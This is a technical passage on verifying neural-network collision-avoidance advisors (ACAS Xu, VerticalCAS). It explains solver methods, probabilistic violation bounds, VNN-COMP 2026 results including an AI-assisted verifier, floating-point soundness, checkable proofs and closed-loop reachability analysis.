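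In the toy network, α equals x, and the star set after the first layer contains the points (α, −α) with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first ReLU's input can be positive or negative, so nnenum splits the set at α = 0. This ReLU leaves the points with α ≥ 0 unchanged and sets the first coordinate to 0 in the part with α ≤ 0. The second ReLU's input has a known sign in each part, so nnenum doesn't need to split again. After the second ReLU, the two parts contain the points (α, 0) and (0, −α), and y is at most 1 in both.

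Two ReLUs could have produced four combinations, but only two occurred. Likewise, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ combinations occur in the ACAS Xu networks. If a piece reaches a forbidden output, the solver can trace it back to an input that violates the property, because it made no approximations.

The order of the search makes a big difference when a property is violated. An early version of nnenum processed all pieces layer by layer and decided about 90 of the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes each. Following one piece to the output before starting the next raised this to about 120, because the solver can stop at the first piece that contains a violation. Further changes mainly reduced the number of linear programs nnenum had to solve, and in 2020 it became the first tool to decide all 180 instances, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. It was often over a hundred times faster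 than the earlier star-set implementation in NNV. Star sets can also be used to analyze an encounter over many time steps.

### α,β-CROWN: adjustable straight lines

The solver α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds like the one that settled the toy property without a split. It works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it until it has a linear formula in the inputs alone. The largest or smallest value of such a formula over a box is easy to find. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many regions at once.

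The α in the name refers to the lines below the ReLUs. Any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

Suppose the solver must determine whether the toy network's output y can be negative. With slope 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1. With equal slopes, the x cancels and the bound is y ≥ 0, so y cannot be negative. The best slopes depend on the property and the region, so the solver adjusts them in small steps, much as training adjusts weights.

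The β refers to what happens after a split on a ReLU. In the case x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly x. With slope 0 for the second, the solver gets y ≥ x, but if it still looks for the smallest x in the original range, it finds −1. It needs a way to use the condition x ≥ 0. Since x is not negative in this case, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the limit:

y ≥ x − βx.

With β = 1, this gives y ≥ 0. In the toy network, the solver could have shortened the range instead. But in a deep network, the solver usually splits on a hidden unit, and the inputs that make that unit active do not form a box. The multiplier β lets the solver include the condition without describing that region.

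Bunel and colleagues had already shown that tighter bounds can save a lot of time. For a ReLU of unknown sign, Reluplex in effect used only the highest possible output as an upper limit, which gives y ≤ 2 on the toy network. Planet, another early solver, used the slanted line that gives y ≤ 1. Bunel and colleagues kept that line but recalculated it for every new region. The best version of their solver decided 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu queries within an hour, while Reluplex decided 79.3% within two hours. Their solver spent 1.8 seconds on each region, compared with 0.3 seconds for Reluplex, but it needed far fewer regions.

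Polynomial constraints can limit a ReLU's output more tightly than straight lines. A ReLU with input z and output w always satisfies w(w − z) = 0, since either w = 0 or w = z. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses constraints of this kind. For the input region of property 1, its output ranges were narrower on average than those from NNV, the tool CORA and α-CROWN (the version of CROWN that adjusts slopes but does not split). The method also proved properties 1, 3 and 4 on all the networks they apply to.

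### Why five inputs make a difference

Halving each of five input ranges once gives 32 boxes, and halving each three times gives 8⁵ = 32,768, which a modern solver can process in batches. Each input split also narrows the range of many ReLUs at once, whereas a ReLU split directly fixes only one. Having few inputs also keeps the linear programs for star sets small, with only five unknowns.

A solver tuned to split the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network has no particular advantage on image networks, which have far more inputs. Halving each of VGGNet16's 150,528 inputs once would produce more than 10^45,000 boxes. Solvers for such networks therefore split on ReLUs, and their success depends largely on choosing the right ones. Image properties allow only small changes to the input, so many ReLUs cannot change sign, but there may still be far more uncertain ReLUs than in an entire ACAS Xu network.

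On ACAS Xu, Bunel and colleagues compared input splitting with ReLU splitting using the same bounds and found little difference. Most of the gain came from better bounds and from choosing the input to split according to how much each choice would improve them, which cut the number of regions by a factor of ten. Splitting on inputs mattered mainly because it made the necessary estimates quick to compute. In separate tests on small image networks, more inputs, wider layers or a smaller margin made the problems harder for every solver they used.

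Plain halving may become impractical even with fairly few inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, did not run it on a rocket-landing network with nine inputs because they expected the number of regions to explode. Their task was harder than an ordinary query, though, because they wanted to measure how much of a region violates a property.

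### How much of a region violates a property

A solver that returns SAT has found one counterexample, but violations might fill half the input region or only a tiny corner of it. Probabilistic verification assumes a probability distribution over the inputs and computes bounds on the probability that the property fails.

Branch and bound can do this with one change. The solver adds a box's probability to the lower limit when it proves that the box contains only violations, and subtracts it from the upper limit when it proves that the box contains none. Suppose all values of x in the toy network are equally likely and the property is y ≤ 0.7, which fails for 30% of inputs. By symmetry, the solver only needs to check x from 0 to 1. The first halving shows that there are no violations from 0 to 0.5, so the violation rate is between 0 and 50%. The second shows that everything from 0.75 to 1 violates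 the property, which raises the lower limit to 25%. The third shows that there are no violations from 0.5 to 0.625, which reduces the upper limit to 37.5%.

An ordinary query can stop at the first counterexample, but calculating the share of inputs that violate a property requires tracing the whole boundary between good and bad inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that counting violations on a finite grid of inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. The paper's exact counter ran for 24 hours on each of five ACAS Xu networks without finishing property 2. A randomized method took about four hours per network and gave ranges for the violation rate with at least 99% confidence, such as 2.35% to 5.22% for one network.

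Boetius and colleagues replaced the confidence ranges with proven limits. They again studied property 2 and treated all inputs in the region as equally likely. They compared their results with exact rates that a later counter had calculated.

| Previous advisory, τ | After 10 seconds | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left, 5 s | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
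| Strong left, 100 s | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| Strong right, 80 s | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The violations of property 2 on these networks therefore occupy only a small part of an already unusual region.

Boetius and colleagues split only on inputs, because the probability of a box is easy to calculate. Splitting on a ReLU produces slanted regions whose probability is much harder to calculate. *BaB-prob* (2025) does split on ReLUs, separating cases where a unit's input is negative from cases where it is not. *PREMAP* (2024) addresses the related question of which inputs lead to a given output. In one test, it approximates the region where small VerticalCAS networks, with a single hidden layer of 21 units, output "clear of conflict". The intruder's vertical rate is fixed at 30 ft/s, and the other three inputs vary. Unlike a single percentage,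 a map of that region could help an engineer locate a fault.

Li and colleagues chose their splits more carefully. Their program samples inputs, keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the boundary between satisfying and violating the property, and fits a decision tree to separate the inputs that satisfy it from those that violate it. The tree divides the region into boxes, and CROWN then tries to prove that all inputs in each box satisfy the property or that all violate it. The samples only guide the splits, so an unlucky sample can slow the proof down without making it wrong.

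One study tested property 2 on nine networks with inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and compared the results with those from ProbStar, a method that adds probabilities to star sets. The table shows limits on the probability of a violation, converted from the study's limits on the probability of safety.

| Previous advisory, τ | Li and colleagues | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
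| Clear of conflict, 40 s | 0.00–1.53% | 47 s | 0.28–6.63% | 316 s |
| Weak left, 1 s | 0.84–7.59% | 241 s | 1.96–10.75% | 430 s |
| Weak left, 100 s | 0.01–4.60% | 249 s | 0.03–12.04% | 747 s |
| Weak right, 0 s | 2.79–7.67% | 190 s | 3.05–8.61% | 274 s |
| Weak right, 40 s | 1.78–8.50% | 360 s | 2.08–12.03% | 577 s |
| Weak right, 60 s | 0.01–7.64% | 386 s | 0.23–8.84% | 465 s |
| Strong left, 0 s | 0.00–3.83% | 155 s | 0.10–8.50% | 347 s |
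| Strong left, 60 s | 2.07–8.66% | 382 s | 2.08–12.15% | 436 s |
| Strong right, 5 s | 0.00–2.66% | 81 s | 0.00–4.60% | 145 s |

The new method took less time than ProbStar and gave a narrower range on every network. Its ranges were narrower only because their upper limits were lower. ProbStar's lower limits were at least as high on every network, so ProbStar is better at proving that violations are common, while the new method is better at proving that they are rare. Taking the better limit from each gives a range of 3.05% to 7.67% for the network with previous advisory "weak right" and τ = 0.

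A solver that simply halved the longest input range ran for over two hours on all nine networks without finishing. This was a weak baseline, because Boetius and colleagues normally choose which input to split by estimating how much the bounds will improve, and their method can report valid limits at any time. The comparison shows that choosing splits well helps, but not that their method would have failed.

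Li and colleagues also misstate property 2, writing that it forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score, when the original forbids it from having the highest. Their numbers fit the original better. A network whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict" would presumably repeat it, giving it the lowest score, for most distant, slow intruders. It would then violate the property as they describe it in most cases, but the violation probability in the first row is at most 1.53%.

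None of these percentages is the probability of a bad advisory in flight, because real encounters do not follow a uniform or Gaussian distribution within the region of property 2, and few would fall inside it. Estimating that probability would require a distribution based on recorded traffic.

For failure rates of a few percent, random testing would also give a more precise estimate. A million random inputs would measure a rate of 2% to within about 0.03 percentage points at 95% confidence, and these networks are small enough to process that many in seconds. Proven limits are more valuable for very rare failures, which random tests are likely to miss. But the 2026 ranges are 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, and confirming a failure rate of one in a billion would require an upper limit millions of times smaller.

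## Competition results and how far the verdicts can be trusted

The solvers described so far ran on different computers, with different time limits and query sets, so their published times are hard to compare. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition, gives every tool the same instances and a choice of rented machines of equal cost. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and three of the tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances.

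### How the competition scores a verdict

A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong verdict, and there is no penalty for a time-out or an answer of "unknown". On ACAS Xu, the tool has 116 seconds per instance.

The large penalty discourages guessing. A tool that is right with probability p can expect 10p − 150(1 − p) points per guess, which is positive only if p is above 15/16, or about 94%. One error also cancels out 15 correct answers. In 2026, nnenum decided 183 ACAS Xu instances correctly but made one error, so it scored 1,680 points, fewer than the 1,770 that NNV scored with 177 correct answers and no errors.

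The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. ACAS Xu therefore counts as much as a benchmark with 12 instances or one with 1,080. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the competition stopped awarding extra points for speed, so a proof that takes 100 seconds now earns as much as one that takes two.

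For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that the organizers can confirm. A tool that reports "holds" does not have to supply evidence, and its verdict stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

### From days to seconds

The table shows how the ACAS Xu queries became easier to decide. The percentages in the first two rows come from the comparison by Bunel and colleagues.

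| Year | Solver | Queries decided | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | 79.3% of 188 | 2 hours |
| 2017 | Bunel and colleagues' branch and bound | 98.4% of 188 | 1 hour |
| 2020 | nnenum | 180 of 180 | 10 minutes |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |

Hardware explains part of the gain, since all three tools in the last row ran on machines with a graphics processor, but the gain is far too large for hardware alone. PyRAT proved property 1 on all 45 networks in little more than a minute in total, while Reluplex took over four days for 41 of them. If the 2026 run-time table lists the properties in order, property 6 took 50 hours with Reluplex and 8.4 seconds with Vibecheck. Reluplex never decided property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to it in 0.37 seconds.

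Ladner and colleagues give these results for all 13 tools on ACAS Xu in 2026:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1,840 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 1,830 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 | 1,790 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 1,770 |
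| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 1,680 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 1,570 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 | 1,330 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 | 1,180 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 920 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | −6,050 |

The leading tools were slowest on two instances where property 2 holds. PyRAT took 13 seconds on one and 25 on the other, compared with its usual one or two. Seven of the 13 tools decided neither instance.

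In 2017, Reluplex reported a violation on at least one of these two instances, but five tools have now proved that the property holds on both. Unless the network or the query has changed since, one of the 2017 verdicts was wrong.

### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, whose group also maintains nnenum, built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that it was created by instructing an AI model instead of writing the code by hand. It combines known techniques, including star sets and adjustable linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

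α,β-CROWN won the main part of the competition with 2,344.0 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. Vibecheck received no penalties on any of the 3,373 instances, while α,β-CROWN received one.

This is good evidence that Vibecheck works, but it is stronger evidence for the tool's counterexamples than for its proofs. The organizers ran every counterexample through the network, but they could have detected a false proof only if another tool had found a counterexample to the same property. That weakness affects every tool in the competition, but it matters more when people have written less of the code.

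### What a solved benchmark still measures

ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes between the best tools, since three of them have full marks and the scoring gives no points for speed. The 186 instances are also the same every year, so developers can tune their tools to them. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing this kind of tuning in future competitions.

The benchmark still distinguishes weaker tools from stronger ones. SuperSimple, which its developer built as a basic baseline, searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the output, then tries once to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting the input region. It decided 92 instances (49.5%). All 54 of its proofs were for properties 3 and 4, which have small input regions. It proved none of the 45 instances of property 1, so that property still tests whether a tool can split a region efficiently.

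A benchmark with well-established answers is also useful for finding bugs in verification tools. ACT reported violations of properties 5, 9 and 10 without a valid counterexample, while several other tools proved that all three hold. The networks are small, which makes them convenient for demonstrations. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* covers all the benchmark's properties as one step in a longer tutorial.

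### ReluSplitter: the same function in a harder form

ReluSplitter makes an old instance harder without changing what the network computes. It looks for stable ReLUs, whose inputs never change sign within the property's region, and rewrites the network so that they become unstable and the solver has to approximate or split on them.

One way to do this can be shown with a ReLU whose input z always lies between 2 and 6. Its output is simply z. The same value can be written as

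ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z) + 4.

At z = 2 this gives 0 − 2 + 4 = 2, and at z = 6 it gives 2 − 0 + 4 = 6. But both of the new ReLUs change sign at z = 4. The slanted line from the previous section gives ReLU(z − 4) ≤ (z − 2)/2, and a lower line with slope ½ gives ReLU(4 − z) ≥ (4 − z)/2. Together they limit the expression to

(z − 2)/2 − (4 − z)/2 + 4 = z + 1.

The solver's upper bound is now too high by 1, although the function is unchanged. Splitting at z = 4 would make the bound exact again, but every rewritten ReLU may need its own split.

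The 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark has 120 instances, based on ACAS Xu and three sets of image networks. The rewritten instances have three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120, while PyRAT decided 94. The benchmark therefore separates PyRAT from the other two tools, whereas ACAS Xu no longer does.

### Queries that compare two networks

The two new sets of ACAS Xu queries in version 2.0 of the query language each have 50 instances, with a time limit of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of either set, so readers have to infer the exact properties from the names and the language.

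| Tool | Monotonic: violated | Isomorphic: holds | Isomorphic: violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 34 | 4 |
| CORA | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| NNV | 50 | – | – |

A function is monotonic in an input if raising that input never moves the output in the wrong direction. For instance, one might require that the score for "clear of conflict" never gets worse as the intruder moves farther away while everything else stays the same. A query to check this property needs two copies of the same network, with inputs that differ only in distance.

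All 50 monotonic instances are violated. This is unsurprising because a network that approximates a table with abrupt steps will probably have small bumps, and a single bump is enough to break the property. The violations are weak evidence about safety, since a bump matters only if it changes the advisory. Because every instance is violated, the benchmark tests only how well tools find counterexamples, not how well they prove properties.

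The isomorphic queries presumably compare networks with the same structure but different weights, such as two of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, or a network and its retrained copy. A natural property to verify would be that the two networks' scores never differ by more than a given amount. An engineer could use such a query to check that retraining had not changed the advice in a region already known to be safe.

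The isomorphic set is the hardest of the ACAS Xu benchmarks for current tools, and only α,β-CROWN decided every property in it. PyRAT proved 40 of the 46 properties that hold, so as many as six of those verdicts may depend on α,β-CROWN alone. On the original benchmark, at least three tools agree on every verdict.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most solvers treat a network as a formula over real numbers. A computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. A property can hold for the formula and fail for the program. Consider this small network:

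y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, the two large numbers cancel for positive x, so y equals x and the property "y is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1" holds. In the 32-bit format, however, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. For every positive x up to 1, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the computed y is 0, so the property fails for every input in the region.

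The order of the additions also affects the result. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors often add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors, so the same network file can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

This example is extreme. In an ACAS Xu network, rounding errors should be tiny compared with the scores, so they matter only where a property holds or fails by a very small margin. But Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs that, because of rounding, contradict a complete verifier's robustness verdicts, and they found some.

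Solvers also make rounding errors. If a solver rounds an upper limit down, it may rule out a value that the network can reach. Rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up keeps the bounds valid but makes them slightly looser. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. They chose a machine without a graphics processor for the 2025 competition but one with a graphics processor for 2026, so the guarantee may not cover all of the 2026 results.

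Version 2.0 of the language requires a query to state the type of number, but that doesn't determine the correct output. Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX, the file format for the networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of ONNX, but it had not announced a release date by 2026.

A more direct approach is to verify the program that will actually run. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) consider general software verification tools, which can model floating-point arithmetic and other details of the code. These tools would have to account for every rounding step in the network, whereas the real-number formula leaves rounding out.

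### Checking counterexamples

Rounding also affects the checking of counterexamples, and the organizers changed their rules in 2026 because of it.

In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the query's constraints by a small tolerance, which in effect loosened the property being checked. Property 3, for example, covers intruders at least 1,500 ft away. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the scaled distance would admit intruders up to 6 ft closer. If the property held at 1,500 ft but failed at 1,495 ft, one tool could correctly prove the original property while another supplied an accepted counterexample to the looser one, and the organizers would have to treat both verdicts as correct.

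Since 2026, the input must satisfy the query exactly. The organizers run it through fixed versions of the ONNX software on an ordinary processor and compare the outputs with the query. There are three possible results:

| Input constraints | Output constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Met exactly | Met exactly | Full points; tools that reported "holds" are wrong |
| Met exactly | Missed by at most 0.0001 | Full points; no effect on other tools |
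| Not met | Any | Incorrect |

The middle row is a compromise. A tool may find a point where two scores are equal, but the reference software may compute them as a millionth apart, in the wrong order. This is not an error in the tool, but its answer is too uncertain to count against another tool that reported a proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could still pass on one computer and fail on another. The rule makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but it does not establish which computer is right.

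The 47 violations on ACAS Xu are therefore more reliable than the other results. For each one, several tools supplied an input that breaks the property, and anyone with the network file can check that input.

### Wrong answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main part of the competition.

| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
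| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers count wrong verdicts together with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer traced many of its penalties to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. All 46 of its ACAS Xu penalties were on properties that really are violated, so Agate may well have given the right verdicts with faulty counterexamples.

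nnenum's only penalty on ACAS Xu was for an instance of property 2 to which seven other tools found counterexamples. Its method is exact, but that is no guarantee that a particular version of the software is free of bugs.

False proofs are harder to detect. The rules require little evidence for a verdict of "holds", as SobolBox shows. It samples the network at many points, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports "holds" if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox earned points for 115 such verdicts, all of which were correct, though it had not proved any of them.

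Another case is ViT, a benchmark of image classifiers, where ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, and warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT's result may be a real advance, but if some of its 200 proofs were false, the scoring would probably not have shown it.

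Two benchmarks address this problem by using instances whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles known to be solvable or unsolvable into networks, using a construction inspired by the proof that verification is NP-complete. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples designed to be hard to find. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one, although the α,β-CROWN team had designed the test. No comparable set with planted counterexamples exists for the ACAS Xu networks.

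The 139 "holds" verdicts on ACAS Xu have better support than ACT's results on ViT. At least three tools with different code proved each ACAS Xu verdict, and none of the 13 tools produced a valid counterexample. But the tools could share an error, because several use the same kinds of linear bounds and most assume real-number arithmetic.

### Proofs that another program can check

A better safeguard is for the solver to write out a proof that a much simpler program can check, so that nobody has to trust the solver. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) do this with a version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*.

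The proof is a tree that repeats the solver's splits. Each branch ends in a subproblem that has no solution, together with a short calculation that shows why. The toy network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, can serve as an example. Reluplex showed that y cannot reach 1.1 by splitting on the sign of a, the first ReLU's input. A checkable proof also records why each case fails. Here it uses the equation that links y to the outputs of the two ReLUs:

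a⁺ + b⁺ − y = 0.

If a ≤ 0, then a⁺ is 0 and b⁺ is at most 1. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.1, so the left-hand side would be at most 0 + 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. It can't be 0, so this branch contains no counterexample.

If a ≥ 0, then b⁺ is 0, which the solver records as a lemma with its own justification. The left-hand side is then at most 1 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the second branch fails too.

A real network has hundreds of equations, and the proof for each branch lists one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and inserts the known limits on the variables, all without any search. If the total cannot be zero, the branch has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other.

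The drawback is the size of the proofs. The solver stores every lemma as it runs because it can't yet determine which ones the proof will need. On ACAS Xu, the average proof had about 302,000 parts, counting lemmas and finished branches. With 16 GB of memory, the solver ran out on 57 of the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4.

Isac and colleagues shrink the proofs by removing unneeded lemmas. Whenever a branch fails, their program traces the lemmas used to derive the contradiction, then the lemmas those depended on, and so on. It can delete the rest once the solver has finished with that part of the tree.

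The program can also remove unnecessary lemmas from the proof of a contradiction. Suppose the toy query were whether y can reach 2.5. With the lemma that b⁺ is 0, the left-hand side is at most 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −1.5. Without it, b⁺ can be as large as 1, and the left-hand side is at most −0.5, which is still negative, so the proof works without the lemma. The program removes lemmas in order of contribution, smallest first, as long as the total stays negative.

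With both methods, the average ACAS Xu proof shrank by 82%, to about 53,000 parts. Checking time fell by 88%, from 66 seconds to 8, but the solver took about 11% longer. These averages cover only the 121 instances that every version of the solver decided, so they leave out the hardest ones.

| Version | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time (5 hours) | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 41 | 0 | 57 |
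| Unused lemmas deleted | 107 | 44 | 29 | 0 |
| Unneeded lemmas also removed, least useful first | 104 | 44 | 21 | 11 |
| Unneeded lemmas also removed, those with most dependencies first | 96 | 44 | 20 | 20 |

Deleting unused lemmas brought most of the benefit and, on its own, decided the most instances. According to the 2026 competition, 135 of these 180 properties hold. The best version produced proofs for 107 of those 135, or 79%.

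Checking the proofs also exposed a problem on one ACAS Xu instance, where Marabou either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check. Without a checker, a user would have had no warning of the problem. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding makes Marabou unstable on that instance.

The checker could also contain errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving facts about them, and proved it sound. A user then has to trust Imandra and the statement of the query, but not the solver. A checked proof still applies to the network as a real-number formula, so it does not rule out rounding errors when the network runs.

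VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. The current time limit would make such a requirement difficult to meet. On a single processor, the proof-producing solver averaged more than four minutes on the ACAS Xu instances it could decide, over twice the 116 seconds the competition allows.

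## Proving that VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS avoid collisions

The ten ACAS Xu properties each concern a single output of a network. In the closed loop, the pilot responds to each advisory, both aircraft move, and the new state goes into the network that belongs to the advisory just issued. If sₜ is the state after t seconds and aₜ is the advisory, the loop is

aₜ = the best advisory of network aₜ₋₁ in state sₜ,

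sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ).

F stands for the equations of motion, and wₜ for everything the system does not control, such as how sharply the pilot responds and how the intruder moves. Closed-loop verification checks whether any permitted starting state, followed by any sequence of wₜ values, can lead to an NMAC. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues consider this question much more important than the open-loop properties.

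### Why correct single outputs are not enough

A network could satisfy all ten properties and still allow a collision. Property 3, for example, requires a turn when an intruder straight ahead is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away. The two aircraft close at 1,940 ft/s or more, and advisories come one second apart, so in at least five out of six such encounters the intruder would cross that 300 ft range between advisories.

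Requiring a turn at every step would not be enough either. Advisories that alternated every second between "strong left" and "strong right" would meet that requirement, but at 200 ft/s and 3° per second they would move the ownship only about 52 ft sideways in ten seconds, compared with about 510 ft for a steady turn. Checking the networks one at a time can't reveal this fault, because each new advisory switches the system to a different network.

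### Following cells instead of aircraft

Julian and Kochenderfer analyze whole encounters by dividing the state space into small boxes called cells. Their method has four steps:

1. For every cell and every network, a solver finds all the advisories that the network can give anywhere in the cell.
2. The analysis starts with the set of all cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each cell in the set and each advisory possible there, a calculation bounds where the aircraft could be one second later. Every cell that touches this region joins the next set.
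4. The third step repeats until the set includes an NMAC or stops changing.

If the set stops changing and includes no NMAC, the system is safe for all future time, because the same cells can only lead to the same cells again. The method over-approximates at every step, so the sets contain every state that the real system can reach, and usually some that it can't.

For VerticalCAS, an encounter begins at τ = 40 seconds with any altitude difference and any vertical rate in the grid. The analysis also adds the highest and lowest cells at every later step, because an intruder can arrive from above or below when less time is left. An altitude of up to 3,000 ft above or below the ownship has 380 segments, which are narrowest near the ownship's own altitude. The ownship's vertical rate has 43 segments and τ has 40, which makes

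380 × 43 × 40 = 653,600 cells.

Each cell requires 81 queries, one for each of the nine possible advisories in each of the nine networks, for a total of about 53 million. ReluVal solved them in 5.54 hours of processor time, less than half a millisecond per query. Each query covers such a small region that the solver's bounds are usually tight.

### One cell, one second

The intruder flies level in this analysis, so the equations of motion contain only the ownship's vertical rate ḣ and acceleration ḧ:

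h′ = h − ḣ − ½ḧ,

ḣ′ = ḣ + ḧ,

τ′ = max(0, τ − 1).

Consider a cell in which the intruder is 100 to 110 ft above the ownship, and the ownship is descending at 0 to 2 ft/s. Suppose that the network can advise DES1500 there, and that the pilot responds with a downward acceleration of 11.2 to 13.2 ft/s². The smallest possible altitude difference one second later combines the smallest h with the slowest descent and the gentlest response. The largest combines the opposite extremes:

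h′ ≥ 100 − 0 + 5.6 = 105.6 ft,

h′ ≤ 110 + 2 + 6.6 = 118.6 ft.

The ownship's vertical rate is then between −15.2 and −11.2 ft/s.

These limits describe a rectangle, but some of its corners are impossible. A pilot who accelerates downward harder ends up farther below the intruder and also descending faster, so the two new values depend on each other. Doubling the first equation and adding the second eliminates the acceleration:

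2h′ + ḣ′ = 2h − ḣ.

In this cell, the right-hand side is between 200 and 222. The corner with h′ = 105.6 and ḣ′ = −15.2 would give 196 and the opposite corner would give 226, so the analysis can cut off both corners.

If the neighboring cells are also 10 ft high and 2 ft/s wide, the remaining region touches six of them, in a grid of two in altitude by three in vertical rate. All six join the set for the next second, and the network for DES1500 determines which advisories can follow.

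### The VerticalCAS results

The score table weights events by their probability, but this method counts an NMAC as reachable however unlikely it is. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore restricted the pilot's behavior more tightly than the model behind the table does. They then loosened these limits by increasing amounts δ until the proof failed.

| Advisory | Ownship acceleration in the table's model, ft/s² | Acceleration in the proof, ft/s² |
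|---|---|---|
| COC | −10.7 to 10.7 | −3 − δ to 3 + δ |
| DNC | −16.1 to −8.33 | −12.2 − δ to −12.2 + δ |
| DES1500 | −16.2 to −8.33 | −12.2 − δ to −12.2 + δ |
| SDES1500, SDES2500 | −16.2 to −10.7 | −13.4 − δ to −13.4 + δ |

The upward advisories have the same limits with the signs reversed.

| δ, ft/s² | Least separation at τ = 0 | Least separation once the set stops changing | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
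| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | No |

The analysis has to continue past τ = 0 because the intruder might then fly alongside the ownship at the same speed, so vertical separation may have to last indefinitely. With δ = 0, the set stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached 0.

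When δ is at least 4, the proof covers every acceleration in the table's model for all advisories except COC ("clear of conflict"). The main gap in the pilot model is therefore sharp maneuvers after a COC advisory, where even at δ = 5 the proof covers only accelerations up to 8 ft/s², about a quarter of g. The intruder model has a larger gap, because the table allows for an intruder that accelerates vertically and the proof does not.

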